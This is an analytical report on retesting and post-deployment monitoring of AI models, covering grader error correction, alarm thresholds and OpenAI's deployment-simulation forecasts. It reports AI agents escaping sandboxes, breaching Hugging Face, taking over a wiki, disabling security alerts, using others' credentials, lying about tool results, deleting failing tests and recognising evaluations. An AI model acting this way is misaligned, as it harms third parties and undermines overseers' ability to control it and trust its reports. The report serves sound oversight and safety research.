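Anthropic's experience is probably the best available evidence against short fixed intervals between evaluations. The company tried a three-month schedule for a year and found that it made the tests worse. Some evaluations in that period lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering.

But the fixed interval also let Anthropic tell that it was three days late. If the rule had been to retest after a "material" change, the company could have argued that no such change had occurred, and nobody outside could have shown otherwise. Almost all the event triggers in the table depend on a word like "significant" or "material".

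A developer could replace such words with a measurement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive and president that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They want to base the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It would also have failed to reflect the change of settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, because the weights stayed the same.

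It seems best to combine a fixed deadline, late enough to allow proper testing, with events that trigger an earlier test. The EU Code comes closest to this. Its main weakness is that its exceptions let developers skip the six-monthly update if they judge that little has changed, even though a fixed date should make that judgement unnecessary.

### Who does the checking

Companies know their systems best and can test them fastest, but they also lose money if a test goes badly. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic also commissions an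 outside review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the greater transparency of Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

In late 2026, companies began giving some outsiders much more access. Anthropic's chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that embedded evaluators, independent experts who can see a company's internal work almost as an employee would, have started working there. According to ITPro, OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in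 the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

OpenAI's evaluators can get access to the checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems they need, which someone testing through an API can't see. But most of their first projects concern training and alignment, and it isn't clear that any will regularly retest the products people are using.

The companies also choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. OpenAI links its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, but it is voluntary. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a stronger arrangement that Amodei has proposed as legislation. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block a release or even internal training if the risk was unacceptable. Outside tests would then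 have real consequences, but a bad test would also do more harm, since a regulator could rely on it to block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

Outside reviewers can improve an assessment even when they agree with its conclusion. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. If the method is unsound, it could still lead the next report to a wrong conclusion, even though this one was right.

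### Changes that no rule clearly covers

If the company behind the coding assistant licenses its model from a large developer, it isn't releasing a new frontier model when it adds web access and memory, so SB 53 doesn't require it to publish a report. The developer might have to reassess the model under the EU Code if such integrations materially change the risk, but it may never learn that the company added them. The EU has stricter rules for systems in "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and some medical devices, but they normally don't cover a general coding assistant.

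Even under those rules, Ferrario and Hatherley explain, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat its assessment only after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Retraining, new software dependencies and a redesigned interface can change how far people should trust a system without counting as substantial modifications. The main duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

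Like the R-BED table, most of these rules can miss small changes that add up, because they don't clearly require a developer to compare the latest version with the one it last tested. A fixed date for retesting would help, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both dropped theirs.

These rules are also poorly suited to harms that reach many people one at a time. OpenAI's examples of severe harm include a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chatbot that worsens thousands of users' delusions might never cause such an incident. In the EU, serious harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident, but the duty to report it begins only after someone has been hurt and the developer has connected the harm to the model.

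Older models are perhaps the largest gap in these requirements. The Code's six-monthly updates apply to a developer's most capable models, and Google DeepMind stops reassessing new versions of a model once it has released a more capable model. People may keep using the older model for years and connect it to new tools, while attackers develop new methods. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model that is still public, but Anthropic can group similar models and cite the tests it ran when each was new.

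## Monitoring what happens in use

Even when no rule requires a developer to retest a model, the developer can learn from what happens as people use it. Monitoring can reveal uses that no tester thought of. It can also show how often a failure occurs in practice, which a test designed to provoke failures can't. But monitoring also has errors, and for rare harms these can easily be larger than the change it is meant to detect.

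### From usage figures to harm

Of the evidence that monitoring can provide, integration and usage data are the least direct evidence of actual harm. They show which companies have built a model into their products, how many people use those products and what for. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests that governments ask for figures such as usage by industry and how often applications let a model use tools. If hospitals' use of a model tripled in a year, an evaluator would know that any medical errors mattered more, but not whether the model had made any.

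Production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that a system handles, gives more direct evidence of what happens in use. People can't read all of it, so developers use graders, usually other AI models, to label a sample. Developers then use the labels to estimate prevalence, such as how many replies per 100,000 contain dangerous advice. A grader can identify the dangerous advice, but the conversation usually doesn't show whether the user followed it.

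User reports are a poor measure of how common a problem is, because people report only what bothers them enough to complain. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because people don't report harmful content that they were looking for. Flattery by chatbots poses the same problem, because some users of GPT-4o gave flattering responses a thumbs-up.

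Incident reports describe particular events that caused harm or nearly did. The company involved often knows first and may not tell anyone. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had written to the site, and the researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page now lists the framework and six initial reports.

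Real-world outcomes, such as fraud losses or hospital admissions, measure harm directly but are hard to connect to a particular AI system. Stein and colleagues want governments to link the different kinds of evidence, as the FDA does when it combines population-wide data on a drug's effects with observations from individual doctors. The FDA can then add a warning label or take the drug off the market.

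| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage data | Companies that host models or build products on them | Competitors could learn which markets are growing |
| Production traffic | The product company and the model's host | Users' privacy and contracts with business customers |
| User reports | The product company | Most people never report anything |
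| Incident reports | The company involved, regulators and public databases | Companies have reasons to stay quiet, and details can help attackers |
| Outcomes | Governments, hospitals, banks and employers | Records are personal and rarely mention AI |

### What privacy rules allow

A company that wants to read its users' conversations has to follow privacy law, its own privacy policy and its contracts. In one project, OpenAI had graders search past ChatGPT conversations only where users' settings let the company use their data to improve its models. When OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave, it used conversations with identifying details removed. Such limits protect users but can bias the results. If people who discuss their mental health are more likely to opt out, the graders will read too few of the conversations where bad advice does the most damage.

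Outside researchers have fewer options. They can ask people to donate their conversations, or a company can give them totals that don't identify anyone. Stein and colleagues note that a company that hosts a model also receives traffic from other companies' applications. Those companies and their users often expect the host not to look at it, though the host may process it anonymously for safety monitoring.

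Outside evaluators at OpenAI can get access to its monitoring systems but can't publish everything they find. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will be able to examine behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

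### The US standards institute's report

The most thorough survey of these problems comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 200 participants. NIST published the report in March 2026 under the number NIST AI 800-4. It divides monitoring into six categories and lists gaps and barriers in each:

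| Category | Question | An example of what is missing or difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Companies lack reliable labelled examples from real use |
| Operational | Does it provide a consistent service? | Logs sit on many separate machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output good? | Researchers know little about how users and systems change each other |
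| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave deceptively when someone monitors it |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Few organisations track violations of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Incident records miss harms that affect many people slightly |

One failure can belong to several categories. If the coding assistant sends a customer's passwords to an attacker, that is a security failure. If the customer approved the action without reading it, the failure is also a human-factors problem, and a company that monitored only security might miss that part of the cause. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them.

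Other problems affect every category. Monitoring has no trusted standards, and practitioners disagree about who should do it and how often. Public incident databases each use their own criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Employees may use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see.

The report collects what practitioners and researchers said, so it is good evidence of what they find difficult, but it doesn't test which methods work. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, before developers added much of the monitoring they now use. Guidance still lags behind practice, and the 2026 survey of open problems by Ziosi and colleagues left out monitoring to keep its scope manageable.

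### OpenAI's three kinds of measurement

In a December 2026 post, OpenAI explains how it measures alignment, here meaning whether a model behaves as intended. It uses fixed tests, observation of models in use, and adversarial auditing, each of which has different limits.

OpenAI often writes a fixed test after it finds a failure, such as a model concealing that it couldn't finish a task. It tracks the results across generations of models, so it can easily notice if an old fault returns. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the post, these tests cover only known risks in selected settings. A model may also recognise that a task is artificial, and a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look fake to the next.

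Observation covers a much wider range of tasks than testing does. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too. Few people would have thought to test for that. Comparing models is hard because users and tasks change, but OpenAI can partly address this by having different models continue the same past conversations. Monitors can also miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and what OpenAI learns from its own researchers' use of the models may not apply to customers.

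In adversarial auditing, OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing time to look for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents change a task, see how the model responds and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user. According to RBC-Ukraine, the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how common a problem is in real work.

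The methods are most useful together. Suppose an auditor gets the coding assistant to delete a failing test so that a program appears to work. The company now knows that this can happen and can write a fixed evaluation to compare later versions. But it needs production traffic to find out how often this happens to customers. OpenAI's post gives examples from each method but no rates, so readers can't judge how much each method contributes.

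### How a grader's errors distort a rate

Suppose 10 of every 100,000 replies from a chatbot are harmful. A grader catches 80% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 20 of every 100,000 harmless ones. It therefore flags 8 harmful replies and 20 harmless ones, and the company reports a prevalence of 28 per 100,000, nearly three times the true figure.

Now suppose the number of harmful replies doubles to 20. The grader flags 16 of them and the same 20 harmless ones, 36 in total. The company sees flagged replies rise by 29% when the true prevalence of harmful replies has risen by 100%.

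If θ is the true prevalence, r is the share of harmful replies that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the reported prevalence is

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Here the formula gives (0.00028 − 0.0002) / (0.8 − 0.0002), or about 0.0001, which is 10 per 100,000. It also converts 36 per 100,000 back to 20.

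Dobi and colleagues point out that false flags matter more than misses when a harm is rare. A grader that misses 20% of harmful replies can lower the reported prevalence by at most 20%, but false flags come from the much larger number of harmless replies and can outnumber the real cases many times. Pinterest therefore adjusts its grader mainly to avoid false flags, and applies the correction when the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the reported prevalence. In the chatbot example, the false-flag rate is over 70% of the reported prevalence, so the raw figure would be badly misleading.

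Where failures are common, misses can matter more. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that graders for AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the defects. If such a grader reports a defect in 10% of cases, the paper's rough calculation puts the true share between 29% and 56%. In one setting the grader flagged nothing, so the calculation can't recover the true rate.

### Keeping the grader's error rates current

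The correction works only if r and f are still accurate. Suppose an update to the grader raises its false flags from 20 to 28 per 100,000. The reported prevalence then rises from 28 to 36, just as it would if harmful replies had doubled, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. If the company corrects the figure with the old value of f, it will wrongly report that harmful replies have doubled.

The grader's error rates can also change when the chatbot changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that applying a grader's measured error rates to a new model assumes the grader makes the same errors on the new model as on the old one. If the new model words its bad advice more carefully, the grader might miss more of it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more generally that people should treat monitoring after release as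 an instrument that can decay.

Pinterest has people label a random part of each day's sample, chosen in the same way as the rest. It also retests the grader on updated expert-labelled examples and keeps the grader's model version fixed where it can. Any company that relies on a grader should probably do all of this, and recheck the grader before accepting a surprising result.

The number of labelled examples matters a great deal. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected figure. With the letters used above, its variance is approximately

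[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

where n is the number of graded replies, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies that people have labelled to check the grader. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

Suppose the company grades a million replies and checks the grader on 10,000 harmless replies and 100 harmful ones. Sampling traffic contributes a standard error of about 2 per 100,000, and uncertainty about r contributes 0.5. Uncertainty about f contributes 18, nearly twice the prevalence itself, because 10,000 harmless replies produce only about two false flags. Grading another ten million replies would hardly help. Small checks are also a problem when failures are common. With 48 labelled examples for each of two test conditions, the correction in *Validating the Comparison,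 Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reduced the difference between the conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

For rare harms, it is less work to have people check every reply the grader flags. In a million replies, the grader flags about 280, of which 80 are harmful. Checking removes the false flags and leaves 8 per 100,000, which the company can divide by r, here 0.8, to get a rate of 10 per 100,000. The company still has to measure r, which is harder because the grader does not distinguish the harmful replies it misses from ordinary ones. With 2 missed per 100,000, people would have to read about 500,000 unflagged replies to find ten.

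The company can reduce this work by sampling suspicious replies more often and giving each of them less weight in the estimate. Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations in its samples this way, without biasing the estimate. For a chatbot, the user's mood might help to choose the sample. OpenAI's study of past conversations found that those in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Counting only those conversations would overstate the rate, so the weights are essential.

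### When monitoring finds nothing

Finding no harmful replies in a sample doesn't show that the rate is zero, even if the grader is perfect. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/n. The same rule gave the coding assistant's 1% in January.

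If the grader finds no real cases in 100,000 replies, the rate is below about 3 per 100,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million replies with no cases found. If the grader catches only a fraction r of real cases, the bound for n replies becomes 3/(rn). For a grader that catches only 20%, finding no real cases in 100,000 replies puts the rate below 15 per 100,000.

The rule also assumes that the replies are independent. If 100,000 replies come from 500 long conversations, they contain much less information than 100,000 independent replies, so using the number of conversations as n is safer. Having no flags can also be a warning. The chatbot's grader normally raises 20 false flags per 100,000 replies, so if it raises none all day, the grader or the logging has probably failed.

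### Setting an alarm

The difficulty with an alarm, as with a retest trigger based on incidents, is telling a real change from chance. Suppose the company grades 100,000 replies a day. At 28 flags a day, it expects 196 a week, and chance will usually move that total by no more than about 28. If the number of harmful replies doubles, it expects 252 flags a week.

If the alarm goes off at 225 flags, it will catch a doubling in the first full week 96% of the time. It will also go off about one week in 44 when nothing has changed. Raising the threshold to 239 cuts false alarms to about one week in 600, but the chance of catching a doubling in the first week falls to 80%. For a single behaviour, the lower threshold is probably better. But a company that monitors 100 behaviours would get more than two false alarms a week at 225, compared with about one every six weeks at 239.

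False alarms take up investigators' time and can lead a company to withdraw a harmless update. Staff may also start to ignore alarms, which may be the most serious harm. Pinterest limits these problems with an inexpensive first check. When an alarm goes off, it reruns the grader on the same items and has experts examine those that affected the estimate most, before anyone treats the change as real.

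The thresholds above account only for random variation in which replies are sampled. Pinterest grades 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area, which should let it detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5%. But Dobi and colleagues report that inconsistent grading and changes in topic often cause more of the daily variation than sampling does. A company should therefore base its thresholds on how much its own measurements have varied in the past. It should also decide how large a change would be dangerous and grade enough replies to detect a change of that size.

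### Alerts about single events

A weekly total can't help a company stop an agent that is breaking into a server right now. For that, the company needs an alert about that one task, and false alarms become a much bigger problem. If the chatbot sent 10 million replies a day and the grader read them all, it would produce 2,800 alerts, 2,000 of them false. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 233 person-hours a day.

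Developers deal with this by monitoring in layers. A check that uses little compute covers everything, a second that uses more compute examines what the first flags, and people review only what remains. If the second check removed 90% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the real ones, people would need 80 hours to review the remaining 960 alerts. But the system would catch 76% of harmful replies instead of 80%, because each layer can discard real cases.

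Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the July attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI's newer monitoring in place. The monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test because OpenAI already knew what had happened. A better sign came in September, when the system flagged a new escape to the internet within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

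Monitoring a large share of use is expensive. OpenAI monitors all tool use in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra and describes the computing cost as significant. By November, it was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings. Smaller companies may have to monitor only a sample, which is enough to estimate how often a problem occurs but will miss most individual cases.

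### What blocked requests hide

If a safeguard blocks a request before the model answers, the log contains the request but not how the model would have responded. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with an attack. A filter blocks 900 of them, and the model gives harmful help to 5 of the other 100. The company would record 5 harmful replies per 1,000 requests whether the model would have helped with 45 of the blocked requests or 800.

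A filter that blocks requests before they reach the model can reduce harmful replies without making the model safer. If the company tightens the filter and harmful replies fall from 5 to 1, the model may be no safer than before. This matters when someone gets around the filter, because the damage then depends on the model. The company should count blocked requests separately and, where privacy rules allow, run a sample of them on a sealed copy of the model with the filter off to estimate how much the system depends on the filter.

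When a safeguard stops an agent halfway through a task, the company also can't tell what the agent would have done next. For example, the company may see in the log that the agent looked for a password, but not whether the agent would have used it. Letting the agent continue on a live system would be reckless, so the company has to test this in a simulation, where the agent may behave differently.

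### Harms that logs cannot show

Some harms happen after the conversation ends. A user might take the wrong dose of a medicine, or a company might ship insecure code that attackers exploit a year later. Other harms fall on people who never used the system, such as fraud victims. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that some harms affect thousands of people but may be impossible to observe in any one person.

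Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 5% of whom would have an episode of depression within a year anyway. If the chatbot causes an episode in another 0.1%, 510,000 users become depressed instead of 500,000. Nobody could pick out the extra 10,000 by reading conversations, and most of them wouldn't know that the chatbot was the cause. Detecting the effect would require comparing users with similar people who didn't use the chatbot, or running a trial in which some users got a different version.

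Such studies are slow, and the system may have changed by the time they finish. Differences between people can also look like effects of the system, since lonely people may already be more likely to use a chatbot. But these studies are the only good way to check whether the behaviour that graders count is the behaviour that hurts people. For example, a company could have excellent figures on rude replies without knowing that its polite replies do more harm.

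### Models whose weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer loses most of this evidence. Stein and colleagues point out that many people still use such models through a cloud company, which receives the traffic and could monitor it. But people who run a model on their own machines leave no record with anyone else, and they may be the ones who most want to avoid oversight. Low rates of misuse on cloud services are therefore weak evidence of low misuse elsewhere.

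That leaves download counts, surveys, incident reports and signs of the model's output online. Watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI-written text, could help, but Rao and colleagues cite research finding that users can easily remove them. Users can also retrain the model or strip out its refusals, so an incident may involve a version the developer never tested.

Monitoring is also less useful here because the developer can respond to what it finds by publishing a corrected version, but can't withdraw the old one. A developer could learn more before publishing the weights by offering the model through its own service for a few months. This would show how ordinary customers use the model, but not what people would do with it once nobody could monitor them.

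## Checking forecasts made before release against what happened

A developer can monitor a deployed system to learn how often it misbehaves. If the developer also recorded a forecast of that rate before release, it can compare the two to see how accurate its evaluation was. Most safety evaluations can't be checked this way because they don't predict a rate.

### Why a forecast can be wrong and a pass mark can't

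OpenAI tests its new models on Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the model's release in March 2026, 11.4 of every 100,000 replies broke the same rule. Both figures can be right, because the test score describes only how the model answered those prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average production traffic. So if a company sets a pass mark of 95% and the model scores 97%, nothing that happens after release can prove the result wrong.

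Suppose a company predicts before release that its model will give 10 harmful replies per 100,000, then checks 100,000 real replies after release and finds 20. If the forecast were right, 20 or more would turn up by chance only about one time in 300. The company would have good reason to think that its evaluation missed something, and it could look for the cause.

A company could try to avoid embarrassment by forecasting far too high a rate, so it needs a score that also penalises overestimates. Williams and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood. For a forecast p and K cases in N replies, it is

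−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the true rate.

Some forecasts can never be checked. If a company withholds a model because of a high forecast, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. If the company retrains the model instead, it needs a new forecast for the new version.

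### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested a method called deployment simulation, in which a new model answers real past conversations before release. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
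3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would react to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

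The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, held from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A forecast needs conversations with an earlier model, so the study could make forecasts only for the last three. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, encouragement of delusions and lying about what a tool returned. It left out business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding tool and conversations with attached files, so its results may not hold for those uses.

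Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on a public research site on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts.

Two simpler methods served as baselines for the simulation. One converted scores on Challenging Prompts, which exist for nine of the 20 categories, to rates of misbehavior using the relationship between scores and real rates for three earlier models. The other used the previous model's real rates as the forecast for the new model.

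### Predicting the direction of change

Among categories that have Challenging Prompts and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. Across all tracked categories with changes that large, the simulation was correct 84% of the time.

The 92% and 54% come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and Challenging Prompts 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where its failure rate was 0.0% for every model and so couldn't predict any change. Without those three cases, the simulation would have 9 of 10 right and Challenging Prompts 7. Including smaller changes, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and Challenging Prompts 16.

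Only four of the 13 cases behind the 92% involve GPT-5.4, although *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, presents the figure as a result of the GPT-5.4 study. The other nine cases come from the forecasts made after the fact. The simulation got all four GPT-5.4 cases right, and Challenging Prompts got two right.

The simulation's only wrong prediction was for sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted that the rate would fall by about a third, but the actual rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

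### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the three forecast releases. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, this means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

A correlation this high is easy to get, because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times as common as others and any method that gets their rough order right will do well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error was about a factor of 1.5 for both.

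A few of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the results varied:

| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
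| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is its forecast for lying about tools. The rate tripled, which would have surprised a developer that had assumed no change, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation underestimated the rate by a factor of 21, whereas reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have underestimated it by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

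The simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. It had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). This doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, since 20 categories are few and the average depends heavily on the most common behaviours. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5, but it hurt the simulation's average more than the forecast for calculator hacking did. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, but would have been much further behind if lying about tools were excluded. The score also isn't weighted by severity, so sexual content involving minors has almost no effect on the result.

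The simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. OpenAI argues that large changes are the most important ones to predict, which is reasonable. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and the assumption of no change is bound to do poorly in categories selected because their rates changed.

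The simulation scored better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories and on average (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because the team corrected two mistakes in its data after seeing the outcomes. One had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse. The other gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse. To its credit, the team published the results from before and after the corrections. The original March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not beat either method by a statistically significant margin.

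The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% but left out the comparison with the previous model's rates. Its readers could easily conclude that the method is much more reliable than the full results suggest.

### Finding misbehaviour that nobody had predicted

A developer can forecast only the behaviours it knows to count, so the method includes an audit to look for others. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have caught it before release. They knew of no other significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations with these models. They call the result limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about when they ran the audit.

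Before GPT-5.4 was released, researchers predicted that no new type of misalignment would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. They then audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new type. A behaviour occurring at the predicted limit would appear about 20 times on average in that sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. They allowed for up to ten new types, so the chance of missing at least one was at most 5%. This calculation assumes that the audit always finds a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, which nobody has shown.

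### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 in simulation on its own real conversations after release. Any difference between the simulated and real rates must then come from the environment or chance. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own conversations with those on GPT-5.2's shows the effect of the changed conversations.

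If the errors from the environment and from using old conversations are each written as a ratio, the total error is their product. If the environment halved a rate and the old conversations doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck. A developer that checks only the final figure could therefore trust a method with two serious faults.

In the GPT-5.4 study, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the study generated replies with different software from the product's, and says it has since fixed this. This is fairly good news for the method, because a developer can improve its own software but can't know in advance how people will use a new model.

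However, the study covers a series of similar models. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, such as make purchases, the old conversations will contain no requests to buy anything. The forecast could miss a whole class of failures even if the environment were perfect.

### Rates that change between releases

Williams and colleagues also tracked misbehaviour from week to week while the same model was in use. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median difference between successive deployments, but for the quarter of categories that varied most, the differences between deployments were larger.

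If this is right, a developer that tests only when it releases a model will miss many of the changes that users experience. But the comparison is confounded because OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during these deployments, so people using the same model weren't always using the same system. Chance may also explain part of the variation. If the weekly figures for GPT-5 come from the roughly 200,000 conversations in the study's sample, each week has about 15,000. A behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would then appear once or twice in each week's sample, and its measured rate could easily double or fall to zero without any real change.

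The researchers checked the study's GPT-5.4 forecasts against only two weeks of conversations, starting a week after release. A forecast that was accurate then could be wrong three months later. The researchers had sampled old conversations from a long period, and later concluded that the most recent ones might have been a better guide. A developer could also repeat the simulation every few weeks with fresh conversations, since the graders and software already exist.

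### Whether models can tell a simulation from real use

Another reason to use real conversations is that models often recognise traditional tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it to classify each one as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, and 5.38% of those from production traffic. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. The traditional tests often had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

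GPT-5.2's reasoning showed a similar difference. The model metagamed (reasoned about how it was being overseen) in 0.12% of production conversations and in 62% to 76% of the records from alignment tests. It explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of production conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the test records. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. This makes it less likely that test recognition distorted the forecasts, though a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

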